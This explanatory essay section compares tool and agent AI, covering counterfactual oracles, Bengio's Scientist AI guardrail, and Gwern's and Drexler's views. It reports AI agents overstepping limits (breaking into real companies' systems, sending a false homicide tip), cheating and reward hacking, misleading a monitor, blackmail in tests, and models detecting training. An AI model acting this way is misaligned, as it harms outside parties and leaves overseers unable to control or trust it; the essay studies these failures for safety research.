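Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful planner could be as simple as a route finder. He argued that it would have to do original computer science and write its own code to beat humanity's best methods for solving Rubik's cube. A commenter replied that this counts against tools only if a system like Google Maps is secretly an agent, which Yudkowsky had not shown. But complexity does make a tool's reasoning harder to check. The algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 others, and it would be hard to say why it predicted any particular rating.

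A tool AI might even advise people to turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong supposes that someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that their money, energy and influence allow. The tool is also one of their resources, and probably the most effective. A plan in which the tool acts directly will usually beat one that people carry out themselves, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The advantage grows as the tool becomes more capable. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could involve copying the software into an agent, or arranging matters so that people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

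The argument only requires a search for the highest-scoring plan that includes plans about the tool itself. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. One commenter thought an instruction such as "make a million paperclips and stop" would prevent the problem, since an agent with a lasting goal would not stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. The same commenter pointed out that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells, but Google Maps only searches over roads. An adviser on curing cancer would have to consider new laboratories, software and staff, and it would be hard to exclude every plan that gave the tool a larger role.

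Karnofsky's distinction offers some protection because a person still has to accept the plan, but how much it offers depends on whether that person can recognise what they are accepting.

Karnofsky later moved closer to the views of the people he had criticised. By 2016 he had made the risks of advanced AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. In essays from 2022, he argued that training powerful systems by trial and error could give them dangerous aims that nobody had chosen. His 2012 proposal assumed that programmers could find the "execute" step and replace it, which is much harder if a system has learned its behaviour in training.

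One contributor to the online discussion *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than supporters of tool AI expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". The second claim is now out of date, because developers have turned language models into agents, largely by adding software that executes the commands a model writes. This reverses Karnofsky's replacement and required little change to the first step.

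### Answers that change what they predict

Even a system that outputs a single number can affect the world through the people who read it. Yoshua Bengio described the danger in an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2026. Suppose an oracle's training rewards it for making accurate predictions for as long as it runs. It then has a reason to lie now if the lie will lead people to give it more computing power. It also has a reason to make the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone.

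Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is a design that removes the reward for influencing readers. It works like this:

1. Someone asks a question that a machine can check later, such as the price of a share in a month's time.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody may see yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens next. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, the answer stays hidden. After a month, the machine compares it with the actual price and scores the oracle.
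4. In the other 99 cases, people read the answer and use it as they like. The oracle's score is then zero, whatever happens.

If $a$ is the answer and $x$ the actual price, the oracle's expected score is

$$E[\text{score}] = -0.01 \times E\big[(a-x)^2 \mid \text{nobody reads } a\big].$$

Suppose that without any announcement the price would average 100, with a standard deviation of 5. Announcing 100 would leave this unchanged, but announcing 60 would start a panic that drove the price to exactly 60. An ordinary oracle that loses points equal to its squared error would lose 25 on average by answering 100 and nothing by answering 60, so it would cause the panic. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer and there is no panic. If that happens 1% of the time, it would lose $0.01 \times (40^2 + 5^2) = 16.25$ points on average by answering 60 and 0.25 by answering 100.

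This works only if the oracle tries to maximize its score on one question at a time. If it also tried to raise its scores on later questions, it could use the answers people do read to make those questions easier. When an answer is hidden, people must also not ask another oracle instead, because the second oracle's answer could affect the price used to score the first.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. That is useful for warning about an epidemic, since people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but less useful for predicting how a plan based on the oracle's own advice would turn out. The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can measure. No later measurement can show what humanity should aim for in the long run, so people could not rely on such an oracle to choose their final values.

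### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a predictor that has no preferences about what its predictions cause. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says he was responding to evidence that the most advanced models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. He blames both main stages of their training. The models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives from it. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results or for pleasing people, which can give them goals that nobody chose.

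His alternative, Scientist AI, takes a statement and gives a probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities found by weighting each of a broad set of possible explanations by how well it accounts for the evidence.

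Before training, software sorts the data into two kinds of record. Most text becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs become statements of fact. If the data contain a thousand posts claiming that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that people wrote them and looks for the best explanation. The candidates must include the possibility that the claim is true, but a shared false belief would explain the posts just as well and fit the satellite measurements much better. Users can then ask whether the Earth is flat, rather than what a person would say about it.

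The second part of the design is training on a fixed set of past data, so the consequences of a prediction cannot reward or penalise the predictor during that training. Developers may add later events to the data for a new round of training, but only as further observations to explain. Bengio compares this to a climate model, whose forecast does not depend on whether it makes people do something stupid.

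Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance and illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the probability that the number will go up, and any announcement between 25 and 75 percent becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number without ever being wrong. The formal condition requires a predictor to treat futures alike if its starting assumptions and past evidence don't distinguish them. Up and down are mirror images here, so any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5 at the mirror position. A predictor that meets the condition therefore cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

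The predictor cannot choose between self-fulfilling answers by itself. If people trust an AI so much that they will elect whichever of two candidates it names, either prediction would be accurate. The design leaves such choices to separate software that follows written rules, such as picking the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Whoever writes those rules therefore influences who wins the election.

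The same software uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before the software releases an answer, the predictor estimates how likely a specified harm would be if it did, and the software withholds the answer if the risk is too high. LawZero plans to use such a guardrail first to check other companies' AI agents in the same way, blocking actions that are likely to cause harm.

Bengio also wants to build an agent from the predictor, by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely. This is close to what Armstrong warned about, except that the builders are choosing it openly. Bengio recognises that a clever agent trained separately from the guardrail might find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, so he would train both as one network and keep the agent away from questions on which the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

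### What the safety case proves

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. It groups possible predictors by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior overall. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then at every step of training,

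$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The proof takes only a few lines, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how small the two numbers are. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, but say that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

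They expect a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 important replies to each user. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But if a single blind spot about slow manipulation caused all the mistakes, one predictor in 100 might make all 10,000.

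They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They also assume that developers have not chosen the data or starting assumptions to produce a harmful result, and that a perfect Bayesian predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail. The last assumption matters because many answers that each seem safe could add up to a serious risk.

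The theorem's standard for danger is what the evidence shows, which may differ from what is true. A predictor that recommends a poisonous chemical can still count as safe if the data contain no sign that the chemical is poisonous. The paper also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, attacks on the system through its inputs, groups of predictors that interact, or agents built on top of a predictor, and it doesn't give a finished method for sorting the training data.

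The system's honesty has limits too. The paper says its design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is getting an AI to report what it internally believes, because a network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words. Bengio is more confident in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

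LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem concerns how rare dangerous predictors are among those with similar errors, so it does not establish that claim. The paper relies on separate, partly informal arguments to show that a predictor would also be good at its job.

The paper reports no experiments. It proposes looking for a counterexample by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. In the interview, Bengio described two further plans. LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also retrain larger existing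 models and measure whether they became less deceptive without becoming less capable. Retraining is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. The team had also already run into a difficulty with it, because even slight retraining lowered the benchmark scores of most open models they tried. Bengio suspected that the models' developers had trained them to do well on those benchmarks.

One experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing models rather than Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained, which would make its good behaviour in training less reassuring.

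Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, questioned whether a system that learned about truth from mathematics and computer programs could apply it to politics or psychology. Bengio replied that the system would probably err by having too little confidence, and that he would rather have one that admits it doesn't know. Admitting uncertainty is good in an adviser, but an unsure guardrail would block many harmless actions, and its users would be tempted to loosen it. Wiblin also raised an old worry that oracles will be less intelligent than agents because they cannot run experiments. Bengio answered that the predictor can calculate which experiment would be most informative, and an agent with a guardrail can then carry it out. Critics also fear that the work will come too late, since leading companies are advancing fast and matching them would be expensive.

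### One guardrail decision

Even a perfect predictor would leave people with choices to make. Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes to move a patient from the current treatment to a new drug. The guardrail can allow this or block it, and if it blocks the change, the patient stays on the current treatment. The predictor gives these probabilities, all of them correct:

| | New drug | Current treatment |
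|---|---|---|
| Death from a side effect | 3% | 1% |
| Death from the disease | 5% | 20% |
| Death from either | 8% | 21% |

The guardrail in the paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It blocks the action if the action would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold $\alpha$, and it treats any decrease as zero change.

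First, let the harm be death from a side effect. The increase is

$$\ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -3.48 + 4.60 = 1.12.$$

The guardrail blocks the drug when $\alpha = 1$ and allows it when $\alpha = 1.5$. The predictions are the same, so the result depends on how much risk someone has decided to tolerate.

Now let the harm be death from any cause. The change is

$$\ln\frac{0.08}{0.92} - \ln\frac{0.21}{0.79} \approx -2.44 + 1.32 = -1.12.$$

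The guardrail counts this as zero and allows the drug at any threshold above zero. Changing the definition of harm reverses the decision, which lowers the patient's risk of death from 21 to 8 percent.

The two definitions differ in how they treat harm from inaction. The first ignores deaths that the hospital fails to prevent, and the second counts them as fully as deaths it causes. Many people would choose something in between. Suppose a death from the disease counts as $w$ times a death from a side effect. Ignoring the threshold and simply comparing the expected harm, the hospital should use the new drug if

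$$0.03 + 0.05w < 0.01 + 0.20w,$$

which is true when $w$ is greater than about 0.13. Someone who gave deaths from inaction less weight than that would keep the patient on the current treatment. Bengio and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that withholding an answer is the cautious option. They acknowledge that where withholding is itself risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis.

The choice of log-odds also matters. With $\alpha = 1$, the guardrail would block an action that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million, because the log-odds would rise by about 1.10. It would allow an action that raised a risk from 30 to 50 percent, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.85, even though this adds 100,000 times as much probability of harm. The designers could avoid some of these results by treating all very small probabilities as equal, but they would have to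 decide which probabilities count as very small.

They would also need a limit for the system as a whole. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and an agent takes 100 actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.05. The guardrail allows every one, but if the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which raises a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 percent.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

In the paper, designers define the harm and set the limits. In the interview, Bengio says the threshold is something "that society decides" and should depend on the kind of harm. He would like groups of countries to govern advanced AI together, so that no single company or government controls it. The technical design does not make designers follow such a decision.

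The definition can at least be in ordinary language. Some other approaches to guaranteed safety would need a formula for harm to people or society, which Bengio thinks is practically impossible to write. If a description of harm is ambiguous, the predictor is supposed to account for several readings and become less certain, which makes the guardrail more likely to block the action.

This helps less when people disagree about values than when they know what they mean but have expressed it badly. The design records "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the predictor will find the moral truth. A predictor could estimate how many people would say that destroying a frozen brain is killing, but someone would still have to decide whether the guardrail should treat it as killing.

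As with side effects, people can make these judgments without specifying final values, and a hospital can revise its rule next year. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that held up against a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their definition can be weaker because they use it only in the guardrail and in their safety analysis, never as a goal for the predictor.

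The task grows with the power of the system behind the guardrail. One of the paper's examples of harm is an AI concentrating economic, computational or political resources in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold". Someone has to set that threshold, and the companies and governments in a position to do so are among those it would restrain. Bengio now considers a worldwide dictatorship built with AI more likely than an accidental loss of control, and a guardrail does not stop people who can switch it off.

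## What happens when today's AI agents are given narrow jobs?

No one has yet built a guardrail like Bengio's, so people limit AI agents mainly by telling them what to do and what to leave alone. Companies now do this on a large scale, which gives some evidence on whether agents stay within the limits they are given.

The evidence comes from general-purpose agents given narrow instructions. None of them has an impact penalty, a quantilizer's base distribution or any other form of mild optimisation, so their behaviour shows how well instructions alone can limit a capable system. It neither refutes nor confirms the designs that supporters of task AI have proposed.

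### Break-ins during a security exercise

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find one piece of secret information. This is close to a task in Arbital's sense, since there is only one flag and finding it ends the job. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model could attack.

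Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish harmful software in a public repository, expecting the fictional company in the exercise to install it. It needed an account to do this, and while trying to get one it looked for a phone number and money to pay for it. Money was useful for finding the flag, though nobody had given the model an interest in money. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that more power helps even with filling a cauldron. The model published the software, and fifteen outside computers installed it. All of them apparently belonged to security firms that examine new packages, and the model used one firm's login details to enter its database.

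An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the machine, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session failing to find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then broke into an outsider's machine.

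In both the last case and the research model's case, the job had become impossible. Arbital's definition of a task does not cover what an AI should do then. Anthropic's researchers reran the research model's session with an added instruction that let it end an impossible task if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When they started the reruns later in the session, with the same instruction but after the model had debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of them.

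In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was part of a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gives roughly the same explanation, that the models believed a false statement about their surroundings. In September, however, Anthropic attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and the other was recklessness, or continuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it did, and all the damage came from the means they used to reach a modest goal.

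A search of about 481 million transcripts found only these four incidents of comparable severity, but most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little opportunity to cause one.

### Did the models know where the limit was?

An agent may overstep a limit because it doesn't know about the limit, because it knows and disregards it, or because it misjudges its situation, for example by mistaking a real company for a practice target. Clearer orders would help an agent that didn't know the limit, but might not stop one that disregarded it. To find out which of these had happened, Anthropic returned the models to particular points in their sessions, changed something they had read, and let them continue.

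Opus 4.7 seems mostly to have been wrong about what it had permission to do. When researchers interrupted it with questions, it said in 89 percent of its answers that the company was real, and in 75 percent that it had authorisation to access the company's system. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission did:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still acted on the real system |
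|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When the system carried the notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. Yet the model could have inferred the limit without the notice. When researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had. Without such a question, permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5 percent of reruns. This fits Byrnes's distinction between learning people's norms and acting on them.

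The research model ran a long series of tests to find out whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. A fresh copy of the model, looking at each piece of evidence separately, judged that 66 percent of it pointed to the real internet, while the original had judged that only 31 percent did during the session. When researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence, it never attacked the real targets, but it always went on to look for simulated ones. Its decision to stop in the original session may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point.

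Mythos 5 showed signs of both misjudging whether the systems it saw were real and disregarding the possibility that they were. Fresh copies of the model judged that 79 percent of what it had seen came from real systems, whereas during the incident it had clearly done so for about 1 percent. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of reruns, as often as without the added evidence. It abandoned that route only when a line of output explicitly identified the machine it had reached as a live one on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22 percent of reruns.

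Reminding the agents of their limits worked only briefly. Researchers told Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns when this reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent when it had taken one turn since, and in 40 percent after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The research model and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. These sessions ran to more than a thousand actions, so an instruction given at the start of a long job may have little effect by the end.

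Anthropic's methods cannot establish what a model believes. The company regrets relying in July on what Claude said it believed, and its tools for reading the models' internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated still persuaded one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

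Later models did better in a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so these figures don't show how often they happen in ordinary work. The two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which this time was true. In coding jobs outside cybersecurity that could be finished only by leaving a sealed test environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

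### Errands on the open web

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions Claude took during ordinary work that did not involve breaking into anything. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects.

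In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in the police's tip form with an invented sighting. The police system marked the tip as spam.

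The list of prohibitions had a gap, like the list of poisons in the burrito example. The model's instructions did not require it to send a false murder tip, and anyone who understood why the list forbade destructive submissions would probably have seen that sending one was a bad idea. The model seems to have treated anything the list left out as permitted.

Anthropic explains most of the October cases differently. According to a Korean summary of the report by PyTorchKR (2026), it attributes them to what it calls persistence, a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping when the model cannot complete a task as given. The model had run into an obstacle in these cases, such as a fee, so ignorance of the limit is a less convincing explanation. According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target,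 the permitted actions and the network boundary. The company adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on software that checks the model's actions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has meanwhile cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### How often do agents cheat?

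Incidents show what can happen but not how often. The widest comparison of rates is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, defeats the purpose of a goal while nominally achieving it, or oversteps a limit. For example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

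OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, the highest. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. The lowest rate shows that a general agent can mostly respect the limits of a job without any of the special designs for task AI. But an agent with a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each of 100 independent jobs would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. That risk might be acceptable for office work, but much less so for a job on which the safety of the world depended.

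*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), helps answer whether agents know the rules. AISI gives models hacking exercises with a defined scope and set rules, and counts any action that breaches either as cheating. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to try, and AISI infers that training methods matter a great deal. In one exercise that a setup mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

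When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often called it permitted. Some of this may be honest misunderstanding, but AISI also found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions before carrying them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules and made exceptions for itself. In the earlier result, Claude Code never overstepped when its prompt stated its permissions, but these cases make that look less reassuring for harder jobs.

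Agents can also learn to cheat from each other, which matters because a task AI might hand parts of a large job to helpers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing a teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. When these agents moved to a new problem with no examples to copy, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. Catching cheats gave limited protection, since 34 percent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

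Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness and 17.2 percent as destructive actions (some got both labels), and rated 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how many jobs went well.

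### Narrow training with broad effects

If instructions are not enough, developers can train an agent to respect limits, but training on one kind of behaviour can also change others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security flaw, and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including one that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6 percent.

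Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to other requests were misaligned only when the phrase appeared, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

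One explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. A person who supplies insecure code is probably untrustworthy in other ways if they do it quietly, but not if the code is for a class. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest on text by morally dubious characters. Training on bad answers strengthened this pattern, and further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour. Anthropic gives a related explanation for tests in which Claude had resorted to blackmail, tracing the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

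The effect can also begin with ordinary cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. This supports the explanation about character, because cheating with permission is little evidence of bad character.

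Anthropic built a simulation based on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. A flaw in training a task AI for one small job could therefore weaken the limits on all its other jobs.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, even though the training had only been about other people's choices. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled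 the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training improved only the behaviour being trained. But developers would need to know in advance whether a task AI's training would generalize, because the AI's most important job would probably be unlike anything in that training.

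Anthropic could have trained Mythos 5 more directly to accept limits. It had prepared exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Before the release, the company trained one version of the model with a few of these exercises. It trained another without them, and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained version of the model further training with a wide range of such exercises. That version's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released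 model.

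## Would limited systems survive competition with more autonomous ones?

If limited AI is slower or less capable than AI without limits, a careful developer may lose its customers to a careless one, and its restraint would then fail to postpone the choice of humanity's final values. Customers choose between companies much as Anthropic chose between versions of Mythos 5, when it released the more usable one instead of the slightly safer one.

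In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern expects tool AIs to lose to agents because agents are worth more money and because acting makes them more intelligent.

### What a person in the loop costs

People take time to act on a tool AI's advice. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which the AI works for five and a person spends five checking its advice and carrying it out. However fast the AI becomes, the job will still take at least five hours. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If the person accounts for a share $h$ of the time and the AI's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

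$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k},$$

which never exceeds $1/h$, or 2 in this case.

The benefit of removing the person also grows as the AI improves. If the person and the AI each spend five hours on a job, removing the person would cut the total from ten hours to five. Once the AI works ten times as fast, removing the person would cut the total from five and a half hours to half an hour, an elevenfold speedup. Gwern concludes that a company may eventually do better with an AI that is worse than the person in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

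Human involvement may not make an AI system's work more accurate. In advanced chess, people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by picking from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

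In response to Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, Gwern also argues that people really want to arrive without having to drive, not to get good advice about a route. He accepts that laws and the fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions. Gwern infers that the best agent will be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. He expects the agent to be better, mainly because it can choose what to learn from.

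Suppose an AI has to find a new material's melting point to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. If the AI has to test random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand tests. If it can choose the temperatures, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the range each time, so ten tests are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. For simple problems like this, choosing the tests reduces the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from order $1/\varepsilon$ to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

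Some skills may be almost impossible to learn without acting. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a tool trained on it would have no successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and adjust. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

Gwern uses "action" broadly, though, to include deciding which part of a picture to examine, how long to work on a question, which examples to train on and how to design the next network. A program doesn't need a goal in the outside world to do these things, so developers can build many of these abilities into a tool. Bengio's Scientist AI, for instance, would work out which experiment would be most informative and leave another system to run it. Gwern's argument is stronger for skills like gripping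 objects, where an AI has to learn from the results of its own attempts.

### General ability from bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, predicted a different outcome, which he called comprehensive AI services. A service is a system that does one kind of task with limited resources in a limited time, like translating a document. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services could do everything people want from AGI, as long as it included the service of developing new ones. Such a collection might handle a request like this:

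1. Software represents the request as a point in an abstract space in which similar tasks are close together.
2. It looks for an existing service close to that point and passes the task on.
3. If it finds none, a development service trains a new system for that kind of task.
4. If this fails too, a broader, slower and more expensive research service looks for new designs and training methods.

The collection is general, but no single part has to be general or have a lasting goal. Drexler's example of a safe component is a superintelligent translator. It might know more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

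Drexler treated curing cancer the same way. Yudkowsky imagined one AI doing the whole job, which would need to know which side effects people object to. Drexler divided the job among many systems that would model cells, plan experiments or compare proposals, while people decided about funding, trials on living subjects and treatment. The law already requires much of this oversight in medicine, so Drexler saw it as part of the job and did not count skipping it as doing the same job faster.

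Drexler agreed with Gwern that AI would take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He thought strategy was different because a good plan matters more than a quick one. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct. He expected leaders to keep this authority unless someone forced them out.

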